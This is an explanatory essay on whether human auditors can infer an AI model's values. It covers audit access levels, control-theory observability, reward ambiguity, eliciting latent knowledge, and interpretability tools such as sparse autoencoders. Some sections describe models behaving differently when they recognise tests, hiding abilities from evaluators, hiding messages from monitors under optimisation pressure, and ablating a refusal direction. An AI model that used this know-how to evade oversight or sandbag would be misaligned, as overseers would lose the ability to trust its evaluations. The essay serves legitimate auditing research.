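# How much of an AI system's values human auditors can see

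## What there is to see, and who is looking

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it, one fragment at a time. Companies build assistants and autonomous agents on these models, and they want those systems to behave in particular ways, such as telling the truth or staying within the permissions a user has granted. Developers train the model on large amounts of text and then on judgements of its answers, rather than writing these values into the program line by line. The resulting dispositions are stored in billions of numbers that no one chose individually.

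An alignment audit is a systematic investigation into whether a model has undesired objectives or hidden behaviours. The auditor may be one person or a team, and usually works with AI tools. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a post from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains why such audits are worth doing: a model that has learned how its developers grade it could show them what they want to see, and so pass ordinary behavioural tests for the wrong reasons.

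### How a language model computes

The program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The list then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the list, draws in information from earlier tokens, and adds the result to the list. A list *h* that enters a layer leaves as *h* + *f*(*h*, *W*), where *W* is that layer's weights.

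Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. In current systems they normally stay fixed while the model is in use, and they are the same for every user. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it runs, including the successive values of *h*, and they change with the input. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The program draws one token, appends it to the text, and runs the stack again to get the next.

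Many models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. It consists of ordinary output tokens that the model takes back in as input, so they can carry intermediate results forward. Because the chain of thought is in a human language, overseers can read it for signs that the model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls this a unique opportunity but concedes that some misbehaviour goes unnoticed.

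Suppose an auditor has all of a model's weights and activations. If the model has 100 layers and lists of 10,000 numbers (round figures, for illustration), a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces a billion activations, counting only the lists that pass between layers. She can reproduce the model's output exactly, but she still can't say what any of the numbers represents. Anthropic reports that a neuron, meaning a single unit of the network, rarely corresponds to a concept that a person could name. One concept typically spreads over many neurons, and one neuron takes part in many concepts.

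Auditors can't fill the gap by rerunning the model either. Its weights determine what it would do with an untried prompt, but the only fully general way to find out is to run the prompt, and there are far more possible prompts than anyone could run.

### Value-relevant state

Value-relevant state consists of the parts of a system's weights and running computation that affect what it will pursue, avoid or conceal, including in situations it has not yet encountered. Observability is how well an auditor can infer that state from what she can see (control theorists use a stricter, mathematical definition).

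A model's lasting dispositions are stored in its weights. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues distinguish a system's capabilities, the behaviours it could produce, from its propensities, its tendencies to produce one behaviour over another. Their example is GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that usually refused to write discriminatory text but could do so when users tricked it past its refusals. Auditors of values mainly look for propensities, which they can't determine from a test that shows only what a model can do.

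Goals and beliefs active during one task sit in the model's activations and partly in the text it is given, which includes more than the user's question. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish the model from the system around it, which also has a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before every conversation) and sometimes a database it retrieves documents from. An operator can put a goal in the system prompt that auditors would not find by inspecting the model alone.

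Dispositions that only rare situations trigger are in the weights like any others, but on ordinary inputs they may leave no trace in the activations, the reasoning or the answers. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* accepts that developers rely on proxies because nobody can put a model in every possible environment. A central research question, it says, is how well those proxies generalise to unfamiliar situations. Taylor (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, a summary of a report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), adds that undesired traits are usually much harder to catch when the model itself is unaware of them. Examples include isolated backdoors, which are behaviours tied to one specific cue.

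This division may not hold for future designs. Among the threats to oversight, Taylor lists systems that store memories as vectors instead of text and systems whose weights keep changing between sessions. An auditor of such a system would be trying to identify lasting dispositions that had changed since the last audit.

### Whether models have values at all

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether any of this counts as "values" in more than a behavioural sense. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) orders theories of belief and desire by how much they require of a system's internal workings. Dispositionalists hold that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, though some versions also include dispositions to conscious experience. Interpretationists hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if assuming that it has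 them and is rational predicts its actions well enough. Representationalists require internal structures that represent what the system believes or desires. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that language agents can have beliefs and desires on almost all of these theories.

Sceptics reply that language models are too incoherent. A model may act in contradictory ways when a problem is reframed, and the beliefs it reports may not match its actions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, point out that people show the same failings, and measure how coherent the models are. They gave each model 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, playing the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For every case they asked 16 differently worded questions, some for a probability and others for a decision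 or a bet. They then fitted a statistical model in which a single number between 0 and 1, interpreted as a degree of belief, has to account for all 16 answers.

For the most capable models, a belief inferred as a single latent number from a model's probability answers predicted its decisions, and one inferred from its decisions predicted its probability answers. The concordance index, the share of pairs that a prediction ranks correctly, was between 0.8 and 0.95, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second latent number brought no detectable improvement.

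That is decent evidence for belief on the interpretationist's terms. It is weaker evidence about values, since the experiment concerned yes-or-no facts and the prompts often dictated the payoffs. It also won't persuade a representationalist, because, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes, an agent might be well described in terms of beliefs and desires yet have no easily accessible internal representation of them. It is also unclear whether these beliefs belong to the trained model, a persona it adopts, or a single running conversation. Smolin and Wilder let models reason for a while, split the run into separate branches, and compared the beliefs they inferred from each. Beliefs shifted meaningfully during the reasoning, so those inferred from one conversation may not hold for the model in general.

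An auditor wants to know what the system will do, under which conditions, and what inside it makes the difference. These questions have answers whether or not the thing that makes the difference counts as a desire. If the structure that representationalists look for is missing, tools designed to detect it will find nothing, but the auditor can still study the system's behaviour. She does need some of the vocabulary of belief, though, because deception is saying what one does not believe. An auditor who refuses to attribute any beliefs to the system, even as a predictive device, cannot tell a lie from a mistake.

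### Who is looking, and at what

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) sorts auditors by what they can access. With black-box access, they can only query the system and observe its outputs. White-box access lets them inspect the model's inner workings, including its weights and activations, and retrain it as an experiment. Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

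Papers define "white-box" access differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes the training procedure and source code, which Casper and colleagues classify as "outside-the-box" access. A reader who learns only that an audit was "white-box" therefore doesn't know whether the auditors saw either one.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system and works with any architecture. It also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong for models that can recognise a test. OpenAI found that models prone to "metagaming", roughly reasoning about what a test is meant to check, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. The direction of the difference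 is reassuring, but the test results still did not match behaviour in real use.

Most of the people looking work for the developer. Sharkey and colleagues also want external auditors at every stage of development, partly because external auditors' incentives are closer to the public's. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, giving them some of the internal resources that its researchers use. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi praises the choice of assessors but objects that they get less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

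Machines do much of the looking. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes it as common practice to have one language model review another's actions, its chain of thought, or both. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which such evidence reveals what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In AISI's pre-deployment tests, many of the properties that support monitorability are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

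### Four steps at which information drops out

In an invented case, an assistant that reviews business plans gives frank criticism to everyone except users who mention that they have served in the armed forces. It praises those users' plans regardless of quality. Nobody intended this. During training, human raters had marked down harsh replies to veterans, and the model learned the pattern.

When a veteran writes in, the model's activations may contain a signal that amounts to "go easy on this one". Or the praise may come from thousands of small adjustments across the weights that never combine into a single signal. In that case, the flattery is still real and costs veterans money, but there is no internal "go easy" for any tool to find.

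With black-box access, the auditor could send the same plan twice, once with a sentence about military service and once without. This would expose the difference at once, provided she thinks to test for veterans. If she samples real conversations instead, and one in 200 mentions military service, then 1,000 conversations will contain about five, and five kind reviews are too few to stand out. White-box access gives her the activations for those five, but not the raters' scores, which would explain the difference. In Anthropic's exercise, teams looked for an objective that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model, and the only team that failed was the one without the training data.

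**A tool decodes it.** Even if the signal exists and the auditor has the activations, she needs a tool to translate them into terms she can use. One option is a probe, which is a small classifier trained to detect one property. Another is a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a sum of a few nameable features. A probe trained on gushing compliments may not respond to a review that just leaves out the bad news. A sparse autoencoder may have one feature for military service and another for encouragement, neither worrying on its own, but none for the link between them. Taylor reports that developers are starting to use simple probes in some live products, but that more advanced methods are still too immature for broad safety-critical use.

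**A person interprets it correctly.** Suppose the tool shows the military feature active while the model writes a glowing review. One auditor attributes this to courtesy. Another attributes it to political allegiance, which is a more compelling story but equally wrong. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) identifies distinguishing explanations that reflect the model's computation from narratives people have imposed on it as a key challenge. If an auditor switches the feature off and the praise stops, she has evidence that the feature helped cause it. Anthropic did this with features in its own trained model and showed that they were responsible for a particular odd behaviour.

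If each of the four steps succeeds 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones have, the whole chain succeeds about 66% of the time. A researcher who tests a decoding tool on signals known to be present, with full access to the activations, measures only the third step and assumes the first two have succeeded, so the score is not the chance that an audit would catch the flattery. The paired prompts skip the decoding and look for the same disposition in the system's behaviour, but somebody has to guess the trigger.

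### A fraction of what?

Measuring what percentage of a model's values an auditor can see requires first defining the total, and researchers define it in several ways.

| The whole | What the figure counts | How a high figure could miss the veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Activation variance | How much of the variation in activations a tool can rebuild from the features it found | The effect may take up a sliver of the variation |
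| Prompts explained | On how many of a chosen set of prompts researchers can account for the model's answer | No prompt in the set mentions military service |
| Planted behaviours | How many deliberately trained-in behaviours the auditors find | Nobody planted this one |
| Episodes flagged | How many known bad conversations or tasks a monitor catches | Each review, read alone, looks merely kind |

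The share of activation variance that a tool explains is one minus the ratio of the summed squared error, (*x* − *x̂*)², to the summed squared distance of the activations from their average, where *x* is an activation and *x̂* is the tool's reconstruction of it. This measure weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, regardless of its relevance to values, so a tool could reconstruct 95% of the variance and still miss the part that an auditor is looking for.

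Three of the four teams in Anthropic's exercise found the planted objective. That 75% is a fraction of teams, all examining one model with one objective, so it doesn't measure how much of a model's values auditors can see. Anthropic also warns against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. Detection rates can be misread too, because a monitor that catches 95% of known bad episodes may flag a tiny share of all episodes or a third of them, and those two monitors would be very different to use.

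None of these totals is the one an auditor would most like to use as a denominator, which is everything in the system that affects what it will pursue, avoid or conceal. Planted behaviours come closest to having a proper denominator because the people who planted them have a list, but there is no list of the dispositions a model picked up in ordinary training.

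## What theory says can and cannot be recovered

Control engineers have an easier version of the auditor's problem, because they can list every variable in their machine's state and only need to know whether they can work out those variables' values from its outputs. Rudolf Kálmán formalized this question around 1960, and for linear systems engineers can answer it with a short calculation.

### When outputs reveal the state

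The state at time *t* is a list of *n* numbers, *x*(*t*), which changes by the rule *x*(*t*+1) = *Ax*(*t*). The engineer reads *y*(*t*) = *Cx*(*t*) and knows the matrices *A* and *C*, but not the starting state *x*(0). Her successive readings are *Cx*(0), *CAx*(0), *CA*²*x*(0) and so on, and each gives her equations for *x*(0). She can solve for *x*(0) if and only if the matrix made by stacking *C*, *CA*, …, *CA*ⁿ⁻¹ has rank *n*, meaning that *n* of its rows are linearly independent. Readings after the *n*th don't help, because their equations are combinations of the ones she already has.

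Suppose the state consists of two numbers and *A* = diag(0.9, 0.5), so the first number shrinks by a tenth at each step and the second by half. The sensor reads only the first number, so *C* = [1 0]. The stacked matrix has rows [1 0] and [0.9 0], and its rank is 1. The starting states (3, 5) and (3, −40) both produce the readings 3, 2.7, 2.43, and no further readings can distinguish them.

The engineer could make the second number recoverable by having it affect something she measures. She could fit a sensor that reads the sum of the two numbers. The rows become [1 1] and [0.9 0.5], the rank is 2, and readings of 8 and 5.2 leave (3, 5) as the only possible starting values. She could also keep the old sensor and make the second number affect the first by changing the top row of *A* to [0.9 0.1]. The rows are then [1 0] and [0.9 0.1], and the rank is again 2.

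Often she doesn't need the whole state. If she cares about only one combination of the numbers, she can add it to the stack as an extra row. She can recover that combination if and only if the new row does not raise the rank. Control theorists also use a weaker standard, detectability, which allows parts of the state to stay hidden if they die away on their own, as the second number in the example does. If the 0.5 were 1.5, that number would grow at every step without affecting the output, and the system would not be detectable.

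A white-box auditor of a language model passes the rank test trivially, because she reads every activation and her *C* is the identity matrix. The test does not cover her real difficulty, which is interpreting the activations. A black-box auditor has a harder task than the engineer because she doesn't know the model's weights, which correspond to *A*. Many choices of *A* fit the same outputs, because expressing the state in different coordinates changes *A* and *C* without changing the outputs. Language models are also not linear, so the calculation does not directly apply to them.

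### One behaviour, many values

An auditor who knew a system's behaviour on every possible input might still be unable to infer its values. In the usual formal treatment, a reward function assigns a number to each action an agent could take in each situation, and a policy specifies what the agent actually does. Inferring the reward function from the policy is called inverse reinforcement learning.

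Even a perfectly rational agent's behavior doesn't reveal exactly which reward it is maximizing. For any function Φ that gives a number to each situation, adding γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from situation *s* to situation *s*′ leaves the best policy unchanged, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each step of delay. Over a whole run, the additions cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ of the starting situation, which is the same whatever the agent does. Ng, Harada and Russell published this result in 1999 as potential-based reward shaping.

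For example, an agent that doesn't discount future rewards walks from an entrance through a corridor to a room, and gets 10 for reaching the room and nothing for entering the corridor. If Φ is 5 in the corridor and 0 elsewhere, the new reward gives 5 for entering the corridor and 5 for going on to the room, so the total is still 10. An optimal agent behaves the same under both rewards, so nobody watching it could tell whether it values the corridor for its own sake. But an agent that looks only one step ahead has a reason to enter the corridor under the new reward and none under the old one. An observer who wants to know what an agent values therefore also has to know how it plans.

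Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the two unknowns together. They describe an agent as a reward *R* and a planner *p*, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy, including rules with biases and mistakes. They were concerned with an AI system that learns what people want by watching them, but the mathematics is the same when people watch the AI system. Even an observer who knows the policy and the environment perfectly cannot rule out any reward function, because for each one there is some planner that turns it into the observed policy.

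For example, the following four pairs all perfectly fit the behaviour of the invented assistant that goes easy on veterans' business plans.

| What the assistant wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Encouraged veterans | Competently |
| Discouraged veterans | Perversely, always taking the action that serves its aim worst |
| Nothing | By giving these replies whatever its aims |
| To give exactly the replies it gives | By taking the most rewarding action available at once |

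The perverse agent is the pair (−*p*, −*R*). The planner −*p* maps any reward to the policy that *p* produces for the negative of that reward. So −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), and the perverse agent has the same policy as the agent (*p*, *R*).

The paper's main result is that choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists normally would, does not help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a pair. Turning (*p*, *R*) into (−*p*, −*R*) takes only two negations, so the perverse account is barely longer than the sensible one. A few lines of code can build either of the last two accounts in the table from the policy, so both are about as short as any account can be. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible account is probably longer, since it has to spell out which biases the agent has and how strong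 each one is. Their proofs assume a programming language that can express operations such as negation in little code, and a contrived language could reverse the ranking.

All four accounts describe the same policy, but the choice between them matters when something changes. If the developer improves the assistant's planning, an assistant that wanted to encourage veterans would get better at it, while one that wanted to discourage them would begin to harm them.

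People nevertheless infer what others want every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which go beyond simplicity and could not have been learned from observing behaviour. For AI systems, some of these assumptions are easy to justify. For example, a developer who has trained a system for months to reach its targets has little reason to think it is perfectly perverse.

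Evidence about a system's internals also narrows the choice, because the theorem concerns policies, and two systems with the same policy can compute it differently. If an auditor found that the assistant estimates how a reader will feel about each draft, and that altering the estimate changes which draft it sends, it would be hard to maintain that the assistant wants nothing. The auditor would still need to show that the estimate represents the reader's feelings and not something correlated with them.

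### Information that a limited observer can use

Claude Shannon's information theory, the standard mathematical account of information, is a poor guide to what auditors can learn because it puts no limit on the observer's computing power. An encrypted message carries as much Shannon information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. In the same sense, a model's weights contain everything about how it will respond.

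Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that depends on who is looking. Fix a set *V* of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. Her loss on a case is minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to the truth. Let *H*ᵥ(*Y*) be the lowest average loss she can reach when predicting a property *Y* without evidence, and *H*ᵥ(*Y*|*X*) the lowest she can reach when she also sees *X*. The usable information is the fall in loss:

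*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y*|*X*)

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. If *V* contains every possible rule, the formula gives Shannon's quantity. If *V* is limited, computation can create usable information, though it cannot create Shannon information. For example, decrypting a message gives a limited observer a great deal of usable information, but an unlimited observer could already have extracted it from the encrypted text. *Conditional probing* (2021), which applies the idea to neural networks, adds that two representations are equally useful to an observer who can use any function if each can be converted into the other without loss. Tools that decode activations are worth building only because auditors cannot use every function.

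Some familiar scores are special cases of usable information. Xu and colleagues show that, for an observer restricted to linear predictions with a fixed amount of noise, usable information equals the share of variance explained times the total variance. An auditor who reports explained variance has therefore chosen an observer and a property, whether or not she realizes it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an assistant softens its criticism in half of a set of conversations. Whether it is softening in a given conversation is a one-bit property, so an observer with no evidence can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half, at a loss of 1 bit. An observer who reads the transcripts lowers her average loss to 0.8 bits, so she recovers 0.2 bits. A probe on the activations lowers the loss to 0.3 bits and recovers 0.7. Those losses correspond to being right about 76% and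 95% of the time, if the observers are equally confident every time and their confidence is accurate.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) stresses that such figures allow comparisons on a common scale. It also defines the quantity for single cases, where it can be negative. For example, a probe that is 95% confident and right 95% of the time gains roughly 0.7 bits per conversation on average, but it gains about 0.9 bits on each conversation it gets right and loses about 3.3 bits on each one it gets wrong. When it is wrong, it leaves the auditor worse off than a coin flip would.

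She also cannot add the 0.2 to the 0.7, because the two sources may overlap. An observer who uses both could recover anything from 0.7 bits to the full 1. *Conditional probing* measures what the activations add to the baseline by comparing a predictor that has both with one that has the baseline and a row of zeros in place of the activations.

Usable information depends on the observer's skill, but too much skill can make the score misleading. The activations carry much of the user's text, so a powerful enough probe could detect that the user is a veteran even if the model did not use that fact. The score would then reflect what the auditor can compute from the activations and might have nothing to do with the assistant's dispositions. Restricting the probe reduces this risk and also makes the score easier to trust. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error in estimating usable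 information from samples, and that bound tightens with more data and loosens with a richer set of rules.

In this example, 0.7 is a fraction of the 1 bit of uncertainty about softening. The auditor knows that total because she named the property, collected correctly labelled conversations of both kinds, and fixed how common each kind is. If the assistant softened in only one conversation out of 200, the total would be about 0.045 bits per conversation, and a tool that missed the behaviour altogether would lose no more than that. She can also name and measure a second property, such as softening for the recently bereaved. But there is no total over all properties for her to divide by, because properties overlap and nobody has thought of most of them.

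### Asking for what the model knows

One way to avoid naming every property in advance is to train a second model, a reporter, that uses the first model's internals to answer whatever questions the auditor thinks of later. The training examples have to be questions to which people already know the answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu described the problem with this in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center. On those examples, a reporter that translates the information in the first model's internals can give the same answers as one that predicts what a human overseer would believe.

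Suppose the assistant reviews a plan with forged accounts, and its activations represent the forgery, but the overseer has not noticed it. If asked whether the accounts are genuine, the translator would answer no and the predictor would answer yes. The trainers have 10,000 examples, all accounts that people could check. Both reporters answer all 10,000 correctly, so another 10,000 of the same sort would not distinguish them. Labelling mistakes make the problem worse. If the people who checked were wrong about 100 of the accounts, the predictor would match every label and the translator would miss 100, so training would favour the predictor.

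The trainers can pay for better labels, with forensic accountants and more time. That rules out a reporter that predicts what an ordinary overseer would say, but not one that predicts what a forensic accountant would say. They can also favour simpler reporters, in the hope that translating is simpler than simulating a person. It may be, but nobody has proved it, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result is a reason not to count on simplicity to pick out the intended answer. Training need not produce the predictor. The training data may fit both reporters equally well, in which case something nobody chose will determine which one training produces.

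### What an observer cannot tell apart

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), a single-author preprint, attributes that failure to the overseer, who cannot draw the distinction on which the right answer depends. It builds a general theory on this idea, representing any agent, human or machine, as a partition of all possible inputs into cells. Two inputs share a cell if the agent cannot tell them apart. The theory's one axiom is that an agent's output depends only on which cell the input falls in, so anything an observer works out, including a verdict or a warning, is the same for every input in a cell.

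In Mahran's worked example, the inputs are 20 solutions to a problem. Each has either valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. A judge reads only the final answer, so the solutions fall into ten cells of two, and the judge cannot tell apart the two in each cell. It tests other agents by sending them a solution and accepting any reply with the same final answer.

An examinee that also reads the reasoning can pass every test by returning a valid solution with the right final answer. An examinee that never reads the reasoning can do the same, so the judge cannot tell the two apart from what it observes. An examinee that misreads 8 as 3 must give the same reply to both, so the judge sees it fail on at least one. Behavioural tests can therefore show that an examinee draws at least certain distinctions, but a pass cannot show that it draws no others.

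With a second observer that reads only the reasoning, the two observers together separate all 20 solutions. An examinee that reads the reasoning and cooperates can now prove that it does read it. One that hides the ability and keeps returning valid solutions fails on the flawed ones, just as an examinee without the ability would, so even both observers together cannot tell concealment from a lack of ability. Mahran concludes that a safety case based only on behavioural tests can show that a model lacks an ability only on the assumption that the model cooperates, which matters to any regulator who accepts such tests as proof.

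The theory's conditions are demanding. An examinee that conceals must know how its judge perceives things, and the judge must try every input to be sure of catching a weak examinee. The theory also assumes that perception is all or nothing and that agents carry no memory from one test to the next. Mahran relaxes the assumption that replies are fixed, and shows that an examinee that cannot tell two inputs apart and answers at random passes on both with a probability of at most 1 in 4, falling to at most 1 in 1,024 after five rounds. The theory leaves open how many tests an auditor needs to find such a pair.

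The same reasoning covers probes. If a probe gives different readings for two inputs, the model represents them differently. The model may also represent them differently when the readings match, because the probe can merge representations that the model keeps apart. An auditor can thus establish that the review assistant distinguishes veterans from other users. To establish that it doesn't, she would need matching readings from a probe that loses nothing of the representation. Finding the distinction doesn't show what the assistant is disposed to do with it. Any competent model can detect that a user has mentioned the armed forces, and Mahran's theorems cover only which distinctions an agent draws.

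The theorem about perfect imitation shows that no behavioural test can expose a system that copies another exactly. But a system that copied an honest one on every input would treat its users honestly, at least until somebody altered its weights. The danger is a system that copies the honest one on test inputs and behaves differently elsewhere, which it can do only if it can tell tests from real use. An auditor who can build tests that the system does not distinguish from real use can counter this danger.

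Another of Mahran's results is relevant to the chain of thought, which the model writes itself. Suppose an auditor has several channels, such as the reasoning, the answers and a system log, and the model fully controls one of them. If the auditor checks the channels against one another and the model leaves the others undisturbed, the model can hide only what all the others miss. One channel that the model cannot influence helps the auditor much more than further scrutiny of the controlled channel.

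### The price of a claim about mechanism

Partitions show whether an observer can separate two cases, but not how much work it takes. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this work for claims about how a network computes. In each experiment, the auditor sets some of the network's internal values, lets it run and records the outcome. A certificate of level α is a procedure that may stop at any time and assert the claim, with probability at most α of doing so if the claim is false.

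Whether an auditor can certify the claim, and how many trials she needs, depends on a number called *D*\*. It is the average evidence per trial, in nats (units based on natural logarithms), that distinguishes the actual network from the closest mechanism that would make the claim false, when she divides her trials among the available experiments in the best way. If *D*\* is positive, any certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs at least log(1/α)/*D*\* trials on average. If *D*\* is zero, no certificate asserts the claim with probability above α, however long the experiment runs.

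For α = 0.05 the numerator is log 20, or about 3, so the auditor needs at least 300 interventions if *D*\* = 0.01 and at least 30,000 if *D*\* = 0.0001. Values this small arise easily. Suppose the claim is that swapping a certain set of components changes the model's answer more than 90% of the time. *D*\* is about 0.01 if the true rate is 94%, and about 0.0001 if it is 90.4%. The number of interventions needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true rate and the claimed threshold, so confirming a true claim that only just holds can take more interventions than anyone will run.

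The theorem assumes a finite set of experiments, each with finitely many outcomes, all with nonzero probability, and mechanisms whose outcome probabilities vary smoothly. He and colleagues also prove that a suitable procedure attains the bound as α approaches zero, even when the auditor knows nothing about the mechanism beforehand. At ordinary error levels, certification takes more interventions than the bound. In a small trained network with the gap of four percentage points, the bound was 293 interventions, and their best certificate took a median of about 1,280.

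*D*\* can be zero. He et al. construct two small networks, one whose units feed back on each other and one that is a simple chain, that have exactly the same relation between input and output at a chosen delay. Trials that set the input and read the output at that delay give no evidence about which network is which. Recording a single interior unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Partial white-box access can fail in the same way. When one unit goes unrecorded, networks that differ in how tightly their parts depend on each other can produce identical data, however many trials are run.

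The team audited seven language models of 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Most of the claims they tested were that a few attention heads (components that move information between tokens) are enough to carry the answer to a simple task. Before testing each claim, they registered it with a predicted range for the number of interventions needed. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each, and 89% of these counts fell in the predicted range. A pilot run had already suggested that the claims were true, so the success rate does not estimate how many claims about mechanism can be certified in general.

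They also certified a claim much closer to values. In five of the models, removing a single direction from the activations stops the model from refusing more than 90% of harmful requests. Certifying this took 120 to 200 queries per model. With the direction removed, the models refused at most 1.4% of harmful requests, compared with 65% to 91% before.

These claims all have the form "some set of components does this", so one example is enough to prove one. To prove that no smaller set suffices, an auditor has to rule out every smaller set. Testing every pair of heads in a model took between 100,000 and just over 300,000 interventions. An auditor who wants to report that a model has no hidden objective also has to rule out every candidate, and she doesn't have a complete list of them.

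### Worst cases and ordinary training

An impossibility theorem usually shows that no method works on every possible system, but not how often a method fails on the systems developers actually train. For example, cryptographers have constructed backdoors that, in some settings and under standard assumptions about which computations are hard, no auditor with realistic computing power could detect. But someone has to design such a backdoor. Ordinary training adjusts weights to improve answers, and it doesn't reward a system for being hard to audit unless the developer's own tests happen to do so.

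The limits in this section depend on bad luck or bad intent to different degrees. The ambiguity about rewards depends on neither and holds for any system an auditor knows only by its behaviour, though modest assumptions about competence remove the strangest readings. A *D*\* of exactly zero requires a twin that fits the data perfectly. Mahran's undetectable concealment requires an exact copy, and the experiments Mahran reviews suggest exactness is hard to achieve. When researchers instructed models to underperform on tests, adding random noise to the weights raised the scores in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. When other researchers trained models to imitate a much weaker one unless they received a password, fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the ability. Both methods change the model, so they fall outside the theorem. They were also tested on deliberately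 hidden abilities, so the results are little evidence about a disposition that arose by accident and runs through most of the weights.

Developers can push an ordinary model towards the worst case without meaning to. Rewarding a model for keeping a monitor's score low favours misconduct that the monitor cannot distinguish from good behaviour. Mahran predicts that when a model has a message to hide, thorough pressure of this kind would produce encodings that leave the monitor's score for each output unchanged, so only a second monitor that draws different distinctions could detect them. The paper leaves this prediction for others to test.

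## How much of a network's internals can be decoded

An auditor has to work out what a model's activations represent, even in an ordinary model where nobody designed them to defeat her. The obvious place to start is with the neurons, and each layer of a language model contains thousands. A neuron computes one number from the list of numbers that enters the layer, then adds a fixed pattern to the list in proportion to that number. Few neurons seemed to stand for only one thing, so labelling them one by one didn't seem enough to decode a network. In one image model, a single neuron responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars.

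### Superposition and features

For several years the leading explanation was superposition. A network with more concepts to represent than neurons can store each concept as a pattern across several neurons, with the patterns overlapping. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023) gives the example of two neurons carrying five concepts. On a chart with one neuron's value on each axis, the concepts can be five arrows from the centre, 72 degrees apart, and the direction of the activation shows which one is present. Overlap causes errors when concepts occur together. If the first and third arrows are both active, their sum points along the second, and later layers will respond as if the second concept were there.

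Superposition therefore works well for concepts that rarely appear together, which is true of most concepts in text (few documents discuss both kidney dialysis and medieval heraldry). It also gets easier in larger networks, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions.

Researchers use the word "feature" for a direction that stands for something a person can name. If the superposition hypothesis is right, the auditor has to find the features before she can read anything, without knowing how many there are or which way they point.

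### Sparse autoencoders and steering

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find them. It takes an activation *x* and computes a strength *f*ᵢ for each feature in a dictionary, setting negative strengths to zero. It then multiplies each strength by that feature's direction *d*ᵢ, a list of length one, and adds up the results to get a reconstruction *x̂*. The dictionary usually has many times more features than *x* has numbers. Training adjusts the strengths and directions to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

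|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ Σ*f*ᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, adds to the loss for every active feature, so training favours reconstructions of *x* that use only a few. Without it, an autoencoder with a dictionary this large could copy the activation through without separating it into features. A higher λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The penalty also makes feature strengths come out too low. If a feature is present at strength *a* and no other feature overlaps with it, the loss is lowest at *a* − λ/2. Some later designs drop the penalty, keep the *k* strongest features and set the rest to zero.

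In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's main models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. The researchers found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, security flaws in code and flattery. They hadn't specified these features in advance, but named each one afterwards by looking at the text on which it was most active. This is the method's main attraction for an auditor who doesn't know what to look for.

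The names researchers give to features can be wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how a feature named "God" might turn out to activate on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to religion. Different teams that mapped the same model also reported different features.

Steering is one way to check a feature's name. The researcher adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model runs, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*d*, and watches what changes. When Templeton and colleagues held the bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. A researcher can also get a steering direction without an autoencoder, by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set.

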